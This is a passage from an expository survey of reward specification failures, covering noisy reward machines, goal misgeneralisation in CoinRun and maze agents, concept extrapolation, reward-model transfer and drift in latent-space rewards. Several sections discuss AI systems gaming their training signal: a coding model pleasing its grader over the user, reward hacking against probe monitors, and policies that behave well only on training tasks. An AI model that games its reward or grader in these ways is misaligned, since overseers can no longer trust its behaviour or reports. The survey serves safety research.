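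*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-4-31B, a model that takes both images and text, as the labelling function. The model's labels now determine the agent's reward as well as its estimate of the machine's state. A labelling error can therefore damage fidelity, whereas in the 2024 setting the reward was correct however badly the agent misread it.

Their method updates a probability for each machine state, but it also uses the model's known error rates and facts about the world. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer cannot by itself complete the task. The following success rates, averaged over five runs, are for a simulated robot arm:

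| Task | Naive | Independent updating | With error rates and constraints | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating did no better than the naive method on any of the four tasks, so keeping probabilities helps little if the updates are wrong. The new method did as well as true labels on three tasks. It fell short on the fourth, the only task that depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model labels least reliably. The method still treats errors at different moments as independent, so it cannot correct for a model that mislabels the same closed drawer at every step. In two other domains, where the labels were accurate, all the methods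 performed about equally well.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) go further and don't give the agent the machine. The agent has noisy sensors for the propositions, and the overseer's only reliable signal is whether an episode has succeeded, failed or not ended. From this information, a logic-learning program looks for a simple machine that explains most of the episodes, but not necessarily all, since the sensors could have been wrong. The agent trains on the current machine, and the program looks for a new one when the current one predicts outcomes too poorly. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), worked only in grid worlds, and the new one also handles continuous movement.

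The main experiments varied the reliability of the sensor for the first step of each task, setting its confidence to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In an office grid, agents fetched coffee, fetched coffee and mail, or visited four locations in order. In a second environment, they touched moving coloured balls in a required order. The learned machines did about as well as hand-written ones on nearly all the tasks, except the four-location task at 0.8, where one set of maps proved difficult. An older method that assumes perfect labels did much worse once there was noise. Longer tasks remain hard because episodes without a sensor error become too rare to learn from. With all sensors at 0.8, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, started to fall at four and collapsed at five.

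Parac and colleagues illustrate this system's independent updating with a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate and a grid with coffee in 2 of 108 cells. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only 0.6513, since most cells have none. If the agent stays where it is and the sensor keeps firing, the estimate rises to 0.8783 and then 0.9573. They call this an overestimate, which is correct if the sensor is repeating one error. But if each reading has a fresh chance of error, Bayes' rule gives a probability of more than 0.9999 after three detections in a row. Independent updating is wrong in both cases because it doesn't account for how the readings are related.

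Parac and colleagues report that the problem had little practical effect in their experiments, but one of their tests suggests that accumulating belief does matter. The agent's reward in this system is the rise in its estimated probability of success minus the rise in its estimated probability of failure, so an inflated estimate of success also inflates the reward. When they made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, the learned machine outperformed the correct, hand-written one, so the machine that describes the task best is not necessarily the best one to train on when its labels are unreliable. In the correct machine, small false probabilities of having finished added up over an episode and could end it too early. The learned machine accumulated them more slowly.

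A learned reward machine can also fit every episode and still leave out part of the task. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, and the only route there passes the coffee machine. Every agent that reaches the office has already been to the coffee machine, so a program that selects for simple reward machines will leave out the coffee step and reward the agent just for arriving. Nothing in that building would reveal the mistake, but in a building with a second route, the agent could earn the full reward without bringing any coffee.

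## CoinRun: concepts that come apart in new situations

The learned reward machine left out the coffee step because the only route to the office passed the coffee machine. An agent can make a similar mistake even when its rewards are correct and it can see everything those rewards depend on.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

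Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. They distinguish this from a capability failure, such as dying or getting stuck, and argue that it might be more dangerous because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be interpreted with care. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against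 the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

The CoinRun agent receives an image that includes the coin, whereas the party robot could not see its guests' ages. A translation from the agent's features to the overseer's therefore exists in both training and test levels. Only generalisation fails. Learnability holds, and so does fidelity, because the score correctly records whether the agent got the coin.

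### One reward, several concepts

The following levels show why correct rewards were not enough.

| Level | What happens | Reward for "get the coin" | Reward for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right end | agent reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training: coin at the right end | agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test: coin halfway along | agent jumps over it and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |
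| Test: coin halfway along | agent takes the coin and stops | 10 | 0 |

Training contains only levels like the first two. If someone had secretly replaced the coin rule with the right-end rule, the agent would have received the same rewards for the same actions and learned the same policy. These two rules are not the only candidates either. Any reward of the form

R = α × (coin reward) + (1 − α) × (right-end reward)

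fits the training levels perfectly, whatever the value of α. With α = −1, the agent would lose 10 points for taking a coin halfway along, yet no training level would count against this rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that training which is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

Different parts of one agent can learn different concepts. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the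 critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the reward was for the coin.

When the rewards fit more than one concept, which one the agent learns depends on the network, the learning algorithm and the training history. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

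In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two different goals in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They scored the objects using some of each agent's choices, then used these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. The mazes are simple, but the results suggest that knowing an agent's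 latest reward is not enough to predict what it will pursue in a new situation.

### How many contrary cases are enough?

The obvious remedy is to include training levels that distinguish the concepts. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 45% of those levels, so it would lose less than 1% of its total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

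When Langosco and colleagues put cheese in a region around the top right corner of a maze, agents still navigated by location unless the region was quite large. In another task, agents earned points for opening chests with keys and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had matched the reward closely in training, but not perfectly.

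Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels that distinguish the true goal from a substitute, or "proxy", may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning to pursue the proxy. Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at this policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

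In their experiments, a mouse had one of three tasks: finding cheese that was usually in a corner, finding cheese that was usually on a dish, or collecting keys to open chests. In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish task, 1% was enough. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

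The paper's alternative is to let a second program choose the training levels by looking for those where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best achievable score, is largest. If the mouse goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the program shows it more levels with cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, provided the agent can observe the whole level.

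Practical versions of the method didn't meet this guarantee, but they usually helped. In the corner task, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best achievable score exactly, was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 0.001%. In the chest task, however, the same program did worse than ordinary random training when it had to estimate the best score. The method assumes that the overseer can train the agent on distinguishing levels and score them correctly, which may be difficult if nobody has thought of the relevant cases.

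### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, treats CoinRun as one case of a wider problem called model splintering, in which a concept or goal that works well in one model of the world becomes ambiguous in a better or broader model. The introduction to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of mass, which has to be reconsidered when someone learns special relativity. Relativity has at least two candidates for the single quantity that Newtonian physics calls mass, and one of them increases with speed.

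Armstrong's formal account starts with a reward R defined on an old model. In a more detailed model, several states may correspond to one old state, and a function q gives the old state for each of them. A new reward R* extends R if

R*(x) = R(q(x))

for every new state x that has an old counterpart. The reward splinters if several natural extensions disagree about situations that the new model includes. The word "natural" is necessary because there are always silly extensions, such as "get the coin, except in level 4,017". Armstrong excludes these by preferring simple rules, so splintering becomes a matter of degree.

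The definition covers two different events. In CoinRun, the world changes while the agent can keep processing images in the same way. A reward can also splinter when the agent's model changes, for instance because its encoder is still training.

Armstrong's proposed solution is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. A program using this method looks for several concepts that fit the labelled examples, and for new cases that those concepts would classify differently. It then asks the overseer which concept is right, or acts cautiously until that is settled.

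Aligned AI tested its algorithm for this, ACE, on CoinRun. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving rewards and recorded what it saw. ACE used these recordings and the original rewards to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to going right. A cautious agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and said which was correct, and the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on the chosen reward.

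| Agent | Coins collected | Extra information about the new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | none |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | none |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | images without rewards |
| ACE agent after one answer | 71.70% | images without rewards, and one human choice |

All the figures in this table come from Aligned AI, which sells the method. They are still evidence that a single answer can be very useful when the question is well chosen, and the ACE agent did turn back for a coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. But Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they call the challenge solved, because the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. Without a comparison agent trained on true rewards in the new levels, nobody can tell how many of those misses came from the hazards and how many from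 the wrong goal.

Acting cautiously was also unusually easy in CoinRun, because an agent could satisfy both candidate goals by going to the coin and then to the right end of the level. In the beer-and-juice party example, a robot unsure whether the rule was about age or seating could not choose a drink for a teenager at the adults' table that satisfied both interpretations.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the approach to photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. A classifier trained on these learned to detect brightness. The company's algorithm, ACE, produced a second classifier and picked out the unlabelled images on which the two disagreed most, so a person could see that the second one was detecting tanks. ACE is proprietary, and the article does not explain how it found the second concept.

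Aligned AI also built a public test called HappyFaces. In its labelled images, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and the other faces have "SAD". A program must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. It also gets unlabelled images, in some of which the face and the word conflict. The share of conflicting images is called the mix rate, and a low mix rate makes the task harder.

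The company's best reported result was an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, where mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. Its average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903, on a scale where perfect performance scores 1. These figures, too, come from the company that developed the method and designed the test. It compared its algorithms with DivDis, an academic method that looks for classifiers whose predictions share as little information as possible. DivDis works best at a mix rate near 50%, because at 50%, with equal numbers of each expression and word, the expression gives no information about the word. At 10%, the two correct classifiers agree on nine images out of ten and share about 0.53 bits of information, so DivDis penalises the correct pair.

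HappyFaces has only two candidate concepts by design. A real task may have many, and asking the overseer to choose between two will not help if both are wrong.

### When the overseer has no verdict

Asking the overseer also assumes that the overseer has an answer. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, Langosco and colleagues point out that choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant lines and not gems. The training reward was for a yellow line. If the designer had never considered color and shape separately, they would be deciding on the goal when they later chose between them, rather than reporting a goal they already had.

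The same thing could happen at the cocktail party. The host forbids alcohol for minors and lists cake among the snacks, but one of the cakes is soaked in rum. If the host never decided whether the rule covers alcohol in food, even a robot that knows the ingredients and every guest's age cannot work out whether a fifteen-year-old is allowed this cake. In the notation of the first section, the overseer's function g has no value for this world state. A translation therefore has no l to match, and better sensors and more records of earlier parties would not help.

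Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not spelled out from preferences that are underdefined. More feedback can supply the first kind, but it is not enough for the second, where somebody has to resolve the ambiguity. The two can be hard to tell apart because a host will usually give some answer about the cake either way. If the answer changes when the description changes from "a slice of cake" to "a dessert containing rum", the preference may be underdefined.

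Armstrong suggests that an AI should become more cautious as its reward splinters further. The AI can do this by detecting disagreement among its own candidate concepts, without having to determine whether the overseer has a settled view. For example, the party robot can bring biscuits instead. Caution is harder to define when every available action depends on the disputed concept.

### Reward models and language models

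Language model developers often use a reward model as the overseer. This network learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. The reward model can therefore misgeneralise before the agent has learned anything from it.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models transfer between datasets with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. They trained a small model on human preferences, used it to label more examples from the same dataset, and then trained a larger model on those labels. The table gives the larger model's accuracy minus the small model's, in percentage points, for three of the many combinations they tried.

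| Larger model and training method | Training dataset | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | +0.52 on another harmlessness dataset |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic Helpful; +6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| Qwen3-8B, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | +4.69 on UltraFeedback; −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful |

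SEAM uses the larger model to write reasons for each possible label before the small model chooses one. Le and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, penalises the larger model for moving its internal representations far from where they were before this training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the last row shows that it can improve a model on its own dataset and still leave that model worse than its small teacher on another.

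Poor transfer has two possible explanations. The larger model may have learned features peculiar to one dataset, as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Or the people who labelled the datasets may have meant different things by "helpful", so no single model could satisfy them all. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in their labelling rules and preferences. ANCHOR's results suggest that the first explanation accounts for some of the problem, because changing how a model trains cannot make the labellers agree.

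Training a language model on such scores leaves a similar ambiguity. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests that a model may already contain several policies, each with its own behaviour in different circumstances, and that reinforcement learning may select among them without changing them much. A policy that behaves well only on training tasks would earn as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

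Pleasing the grader and serving the user can be just as hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that learns its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python. If the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes them too. To separate these motives, the paper gives the model contrasting beliefs, in which the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another. A reward-seeking model should then change its behaviour to match what it believes the grader wants.

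## Rewards computed in a learned latent space that keeps changing

In CoinRun, a coin was worth 10 points throughout training, and the agent failed because it learned a different concept. In some other systems, a program computes the reward from the output of an encoder that the agent's training keeps updating, so the score for the same situation can rise or fall.

The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum. Let x be an observation, such as a camera image, and let h(x) be the vector that the encoder produces from it. The overseer picks a vector of weights w, and the reward is

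r(x) = w · h(x),

which means multiplying the matching entries of w and h(x) and adding up the results. A well-chosen w acts as a translation, but the overseer chose it for one version of the encoder.

Suppose that some time later the agent's behaviour has changed, so that it meets x′ where it used to meet x, and training has changed the encoder from h to h′. The change in reward has two parts:

w · h′(x′) − w · h(x) = w · [h(x′) − h(x)] + w · [h′(x′) − h(x′)].

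The term with h(x′) − h(x) uses the old encoder for both observations, so it measures the effect of new behaviour. The term with h′(x′) − h(x′) compares the two encoders on the same observation, so it measures the effect of changing the encoder. A graph of reward during training shows only the sum, so an upward slope could come from either term. To separate them, researchers have to save some observations and encode them again with each new version of the encoder.

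### A rotation that raises the reward

Take w = (1, 0) and h(x) = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a reward of 0.6. Now suppose that further training rotates the whole latent space clockwise by about 53 degrees. The new encoding is

h′(x) = (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = (1, 0),

and the reward is 1.0. The agent is in the same place and has done nothing new, so the whole gain of 0.4 comes from the encoder.

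The rotation can also reverse a preference. Let y be another observation with h(y) = (0.8, −0.6). Before the rotation, y had a reward of 0.8, which was higher than x's. Afterwards, its encoding is (0, −1) and its reward is 0, so an agent that had correctly learned to seek y would now get more reward by going to x.

Ordinary training may do nothing to prevent this. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so a network that predicts the next encoding will be just as accurate if it rotates too. The encoder has also lost no information. Only w is out of date, and rotating it to w′ = (0.6, −0.8) restores the old rewards of 0.6 for x and 0.8 for y.

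Encoders can also change in ways that are harder to undo. If all the encodings shrink to a tenth of their size, the reward for x falls from 0.6 to 0.06, but the squared error of a network that predicts encodings falls a hundredfold, so training can favour shrinking them. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) describes this as latent scale collapse, which can happen when one encoder supplies both the inputs and the targets of a prediction. If the encoder maps x and y to the same vector, they receive the same reward for every choice of w.

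### Goals in a learned image space

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced a method called RIG, in which a robot practises reaching goals that nobody has designed. Its encoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short vectors and reconstruct them. For each attempt, the robot draws a goal vector z_g at random from the latent space. If z is the encoding of what the camera shows, the reward is

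r = −‖z − z_g‖,

the distance to the goal with a minus sign. RIG retrains the encoder at intervals on the images the robot has collected, so the measure of distance changes as the robot learns.

A rotation matters less here, depending on how the program stores the goal. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) writes the RIG reward as the distance between an encoded state and an encoded goal. If the program stores the goal as an image and uses the current encoder for both the state and the goal, a rotation doesn't change the distance. But if it has stored the vector z_g = (0.6, 0.8), then x was at the goal before the rotation and is about 0.89 away from it afterwards, because the same vector now represents a different place. RIG reduces this problem by drawing new goals and recomputing rewards when it learns from stored experience.

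A reward based on distances in the latent space changes if the encoder stretches or collapses that space. For example, an encoder that mapped every image to a single point would give the robot a perfect reward for every goal.

*Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift in systems like RIG. The meaning of the vectors the agent receives keeps changing, which makes its policy unstable. The images the encoder receives also change, because the agent reaches new places. Castanet and colleagues want to reduce the change in meaning but encourage the change in images, since an encoder can't learn about places the agent never visits.

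RIG can get stuck because its goals come from the latent space, which mostly represents familiar places. The robot practises reaching those places and collects more images of them. In one maze, it never got past the first U-turn. Skew-Fit counters this by giving rare images more weight when it trains the encoder. DRAG, a later method by Castanet and colleagues, trains a second network to choose the weights, so that similar images get similar weights and the weighting changes more smoothly.

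The researchers tested DRAG, RIG and Skew-Fit on four mazes and a simulated robot arm boxed in by walls, for 4 million steps with six random seeds each. The agents earned rewards in the latent space, but they measured success by true positions so that a drifting encoder could not inflate the results. DRAG learned to reach about 80% of the test goals. RIG stayed below 60% even with the best of four added rules for choosing goals, and Skew-Fit often escaped the bottleneck but was unstable.

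Castanet and colleagues also measured drift. They encoded a fixed set of images, spread evenly over each maze, and recorded how far the encodings moved every 40,000 training steps. The encodings moved more under DRAG than under RIG, where movement eventually fell almost to zero. RIG's encoder was steady because the robot had stopped finding anything new, so low drift alone is not a good sign. A pure rotation would also register as a large movement, even though it preserves the distances between encoded images. To check a particular reward, it is better to recompute that reward on the fixed images.

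### Curiosity

An agent can also earn reward for going where its predictions fail. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trains an encoder and a forward model, which predicts the next state's encoding from the current state's encoding and the agent's action. The reward is the size of the prediction error, so the agent has a reason to leave places it can already predict.

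A drifting encoder can make a familiar state look new. Suppose the forward model has learned to predict (0.6, 0.8) for the state x. After the rotation, the encoder produces (1, 0), and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.8. Until the forward model learns the new encoding, the agent earns a reward for revisiting a familiar state.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) pointed out that a curiosity reward computed in a learned latent space shifts during training because both the forward model and the features change. The forward model has to change, because curiosity should fade as the agent learns, but the features can stay fixed. The simplest way to keep them fixed is to give the encoder random weights and never train it, though random features may leave out something important. Raw pixels are equally stable and leave nothing out, but there are so many that prediction becomes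 difficult. The study's learned features kept changing during training.

### Rewards read from a language model's features

A more ambitious use of the same idea is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to estimate something like the truth of a claim. The simplest probe is the vector w. If the probe's output becomes a reward, the overseer can use information that the model represents but doesn't reliably state.

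*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model must then maintain, retract or correct each claim, and further probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward combines these scores with checks that the text is readable and on topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

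The trained model made 58% fewer false statements when it was used with the probes that flag doubtful claims and the best of 32 attempts was chosen for each correction. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model's ordinary answers becoming more accurate, 13 from corrections to individual claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Prasad and colleagues estimated that the probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had done the scoring.

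During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues applied the probes to the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 candidate corrections. The share of false claims that the model fixed or retracted hardly changed.

This result is encouraging, but the test used only one seed, and choosing the best candidate requires only that the probe rank candidates correctly, so the test would not detect a drift that raised every score equally. Also, because the probes read a frozen copy, the model could not earn reward by changing the activations they read. The test therefore gives little indication of what would happen if the probes read the model being trained. More generally, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based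 Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its success during training.

A reward computed from a frozen copy's activations cannot distinguish two answers with the same words, however differently the trained model arrived at them, because those activations depend only on the text. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls the general problem textual reward aliasing, in which different internal processes produce indistinguishable text and so receive the same reward. It proposes a small reward model that scores reasoning using signals from attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. If these signals come from the model in training, the reward can distinguish more of these processes, but it is again exposed to drift.

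### Measuring the drift

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compares a frozen encoder with one that changes during training. Chu used reinforcement learning to train Meta's language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The reward was an ordinary reward model's score plus 0.3 times the output of a small extra network, whose weights Chu fixed before the reinforcement learning began. The network's input was the language model's encodings of the prompt and the answer, taken from the second-to-last layer. These encodings came from a frozen copy of the language model in one version and from the model being trained in the other.

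| | No extra network | Evolving encoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the extra network's output over 1,000 training steps | – | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 90.8% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to compare answers, with a correction for length. Chu's conclusion that the frozen encoder is essential is a little too strong, because the version with the evolving encoder still beat the one with no extra network, keeping 2.8 of the 6.5 points gained with the frozen encoder. The main reward model, which did not depend on the drifting encodings, may have kept the score from falling further.

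Chu proves that drift can change the network's output by at most a constant L times the distance the encodings have moved. For the reward w · h(x), L is the length of w, so in the rotation example the limit is about 0.89 and the actual change is 0.4. With a frozen encoder, the encodings of a given text do not move, so the limit is zero. The variance of 0.002 measured with a frozen encoder must therefore have another source, most likely that the model was writing different answers as it learned. Since this source seems to contribute little, most of the 0.087 probably came from the encoder.

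Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, isolate the encoder's contribution more cleanly because they compare activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. For each layer they studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to something recognisable. They trained it on activations from all the checkpoints together, so each direction keeps the same place in the dictionary throughout and the checkpoints can be compared.

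The drift was small, gradual and uneven. The largest change in any feature's average activation (on a standardised scale) was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Roughly ten features accounted for much of the change. Features for formatting and the start of new reasoning steps became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

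These results suggest that Chu's extra network took its input from a part of the model that is especially likely to drift. A probe on an earlier layer might be steadier, but neither Chu nor Du and colleagues tested whether an earlier layer would contain the information needed to compute the reward. Du and colleagues' model was also rewarded for its answers, so its training did not specifically encourage changes in the features a probe would read.

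Drift can be much more severe when an encoder learns from scratch. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026), a robot learns a task from recordings of it, with no rewards or labelled actions. A reward network learns to score the recordings higher than the robot's own attempts. The network's input comes from an encoder that trains at the same time, but only to predict future encodings. In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up and place a block with a success rate of 82%.

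In a simulated block-pushing task, Han and colleagues let the training signals for reward and value change the encoder as well. In four of five runs, the encodings of the recordings shrank almost to a single point for part of the training. The reward network could then no longer distinguish the recordings from the robot's attempts. Average successes over a run fell from 244 to 100.

The reward also drifted in the normal version. Han and colleagues scored one fixed set of robot movements with the reward from every checkpoint and compared the rankings. The rankings changed quickly at first and then settled. This comparison measures the combined effect of changes in the encoder and the reward network. It is more useful than measuring the movement of the encodings, because a rotation of the encodings that the reward network has already corrected for doesn't affect it.

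While the reward was changing, the robot's policy lagged behind it. After 200 rounds of training, a planner that searched for good actions under the current reward succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 36% for the policy alone. By round 500, the policy succeeded in 63% of trials and the planner in 34%. The reward still agreed with true success as well as before, so Han and colleagues attribute the reversal to the planner's search. A changing reward therefore makes learning harder even if every version of it is reasonable, because the agent is always learning from scores that are slightly out of date.

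One check on a real robot shows that correlation can be misleading as a way to validate a reward. The trained reward correlated strongly with how close the block ended up to its target. But reward networks with random weights gave correlations of similar strength, some positive and some negative, because almost any function of the camera image depends on where the block is. Training had only made the sign correct, and a rotation of 180 degrees would reverse it without weakening the correlation.

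### What each remedy gives up

The rotation example shows how the main remedies differ. For the slowly updated copy, the table assumes a simple linear encoder.

| Remedy | Reward for x after the rotation | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the encoder | 0.6 | the ability to learn new distinctions |
| Blocked gradients | 1.0, if other training causes the rotation | features shaped by the task |
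| Slowly updated copy | 0.62 after one 5% update, then approaching 1.0 | up-to-date features |
| Penalty on drift | between 0.6 and 1.0 | some useful changes to the encoder |
| Periodic refitting of w | 0.6, if the new labels are accurate | independence from further labels |

A frozen copy is the only one of these that rules out encoder drift completely, and it can work very well if the encoder already represents what matters. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder on robot videos to separate changes that matter to a task from changes in things like lighting. Their reward, DiTaR, then measures whether a robot's movements increasingly resemble the task shown in the videos. Across 12 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, robots with this reward averaged a 94.3% success rate, compared with 65.2% for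 the best other reward learned from video and 56.8% for the benchmark's own reward alone.

However, a stable reward is of little use if it is computed from the wrong features. On four tasks from another benchmark, ManiSkill, DiTaR reached 87.5%, but the other three learned rewards all did worse than the benchmark's own reward, which reached 74.6%.

Even good features may not cover situations the agent meets later. Suppose someone had frozen RIG's encoder while the robot was still stuck at the first bend of the maze. The encoder would have no reliable way to represent the corridors beyond, and a reward for reaching the exit could fail as soon as the robot got near the exit. Freezing the encoder, which protected the reward's meaning, also causes this failure of generalisation.

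Blocking gradients stops the reward from reshaping the encoder, which still learns from prediction. This was enough to prevent the collapse in Han and colleagues' experiment. Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) note in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* that training everything together can be unstable but can also produce a more compact representation focused on the task. An encoder that learns only to predict can still rotate its latent space, and it may drop a distinction that the reward depends on, as Kim's proposition about latent states allows.

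DRAG uses a slowly updated copy of its main encoder. After each update, the copy moves 5% of the way towards the main encoder, so it closes about half of any gap in 14 updates. Castanet and colleagues found that using the latest encoder directly was less stable, while a rate of 1% was too slow. The copy gives the agent time to adapt, but it eventually makes every change that the main encoder makes, including the harmful ones.

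Another option is to describe each state by its similarity to reference observations, or anchors. Suppose the reward in the rotation example is the similarity of x to an anchor whose encoding was (1, 0). The rotation moves the anchor to (0.6, −0.8) and x to (1, 0), and their similarity is still 0.6. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses such descriptions to connect encoders and controllers that were trained separately. It also uses a slowly updated average of the anchors' encodings, because every training step shifts them.

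*RAIL*, the method for training students and teachers on a shared representation, blocks gradients and penalises drift. It freezes a copy of the encoders at the start of each round and penalises the new encoders if they change the policy's outputs for the same observations. The encoders can still change in any way that does not affect the policy. The equivalent for a reward would be to penalise changes in w · h(x), though this would also preserve any mistakes in the old scores.

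Because the method takes a new copy every round, the penalty limits how fast the encoding drifts but not how far. A penalty on changes in the encoding's direction would have the same weakness. Ten rotations of 5.3 degrees add up to the full 53 degrees, yet the similarity between the old and new encodings of x is 0.996 each time.

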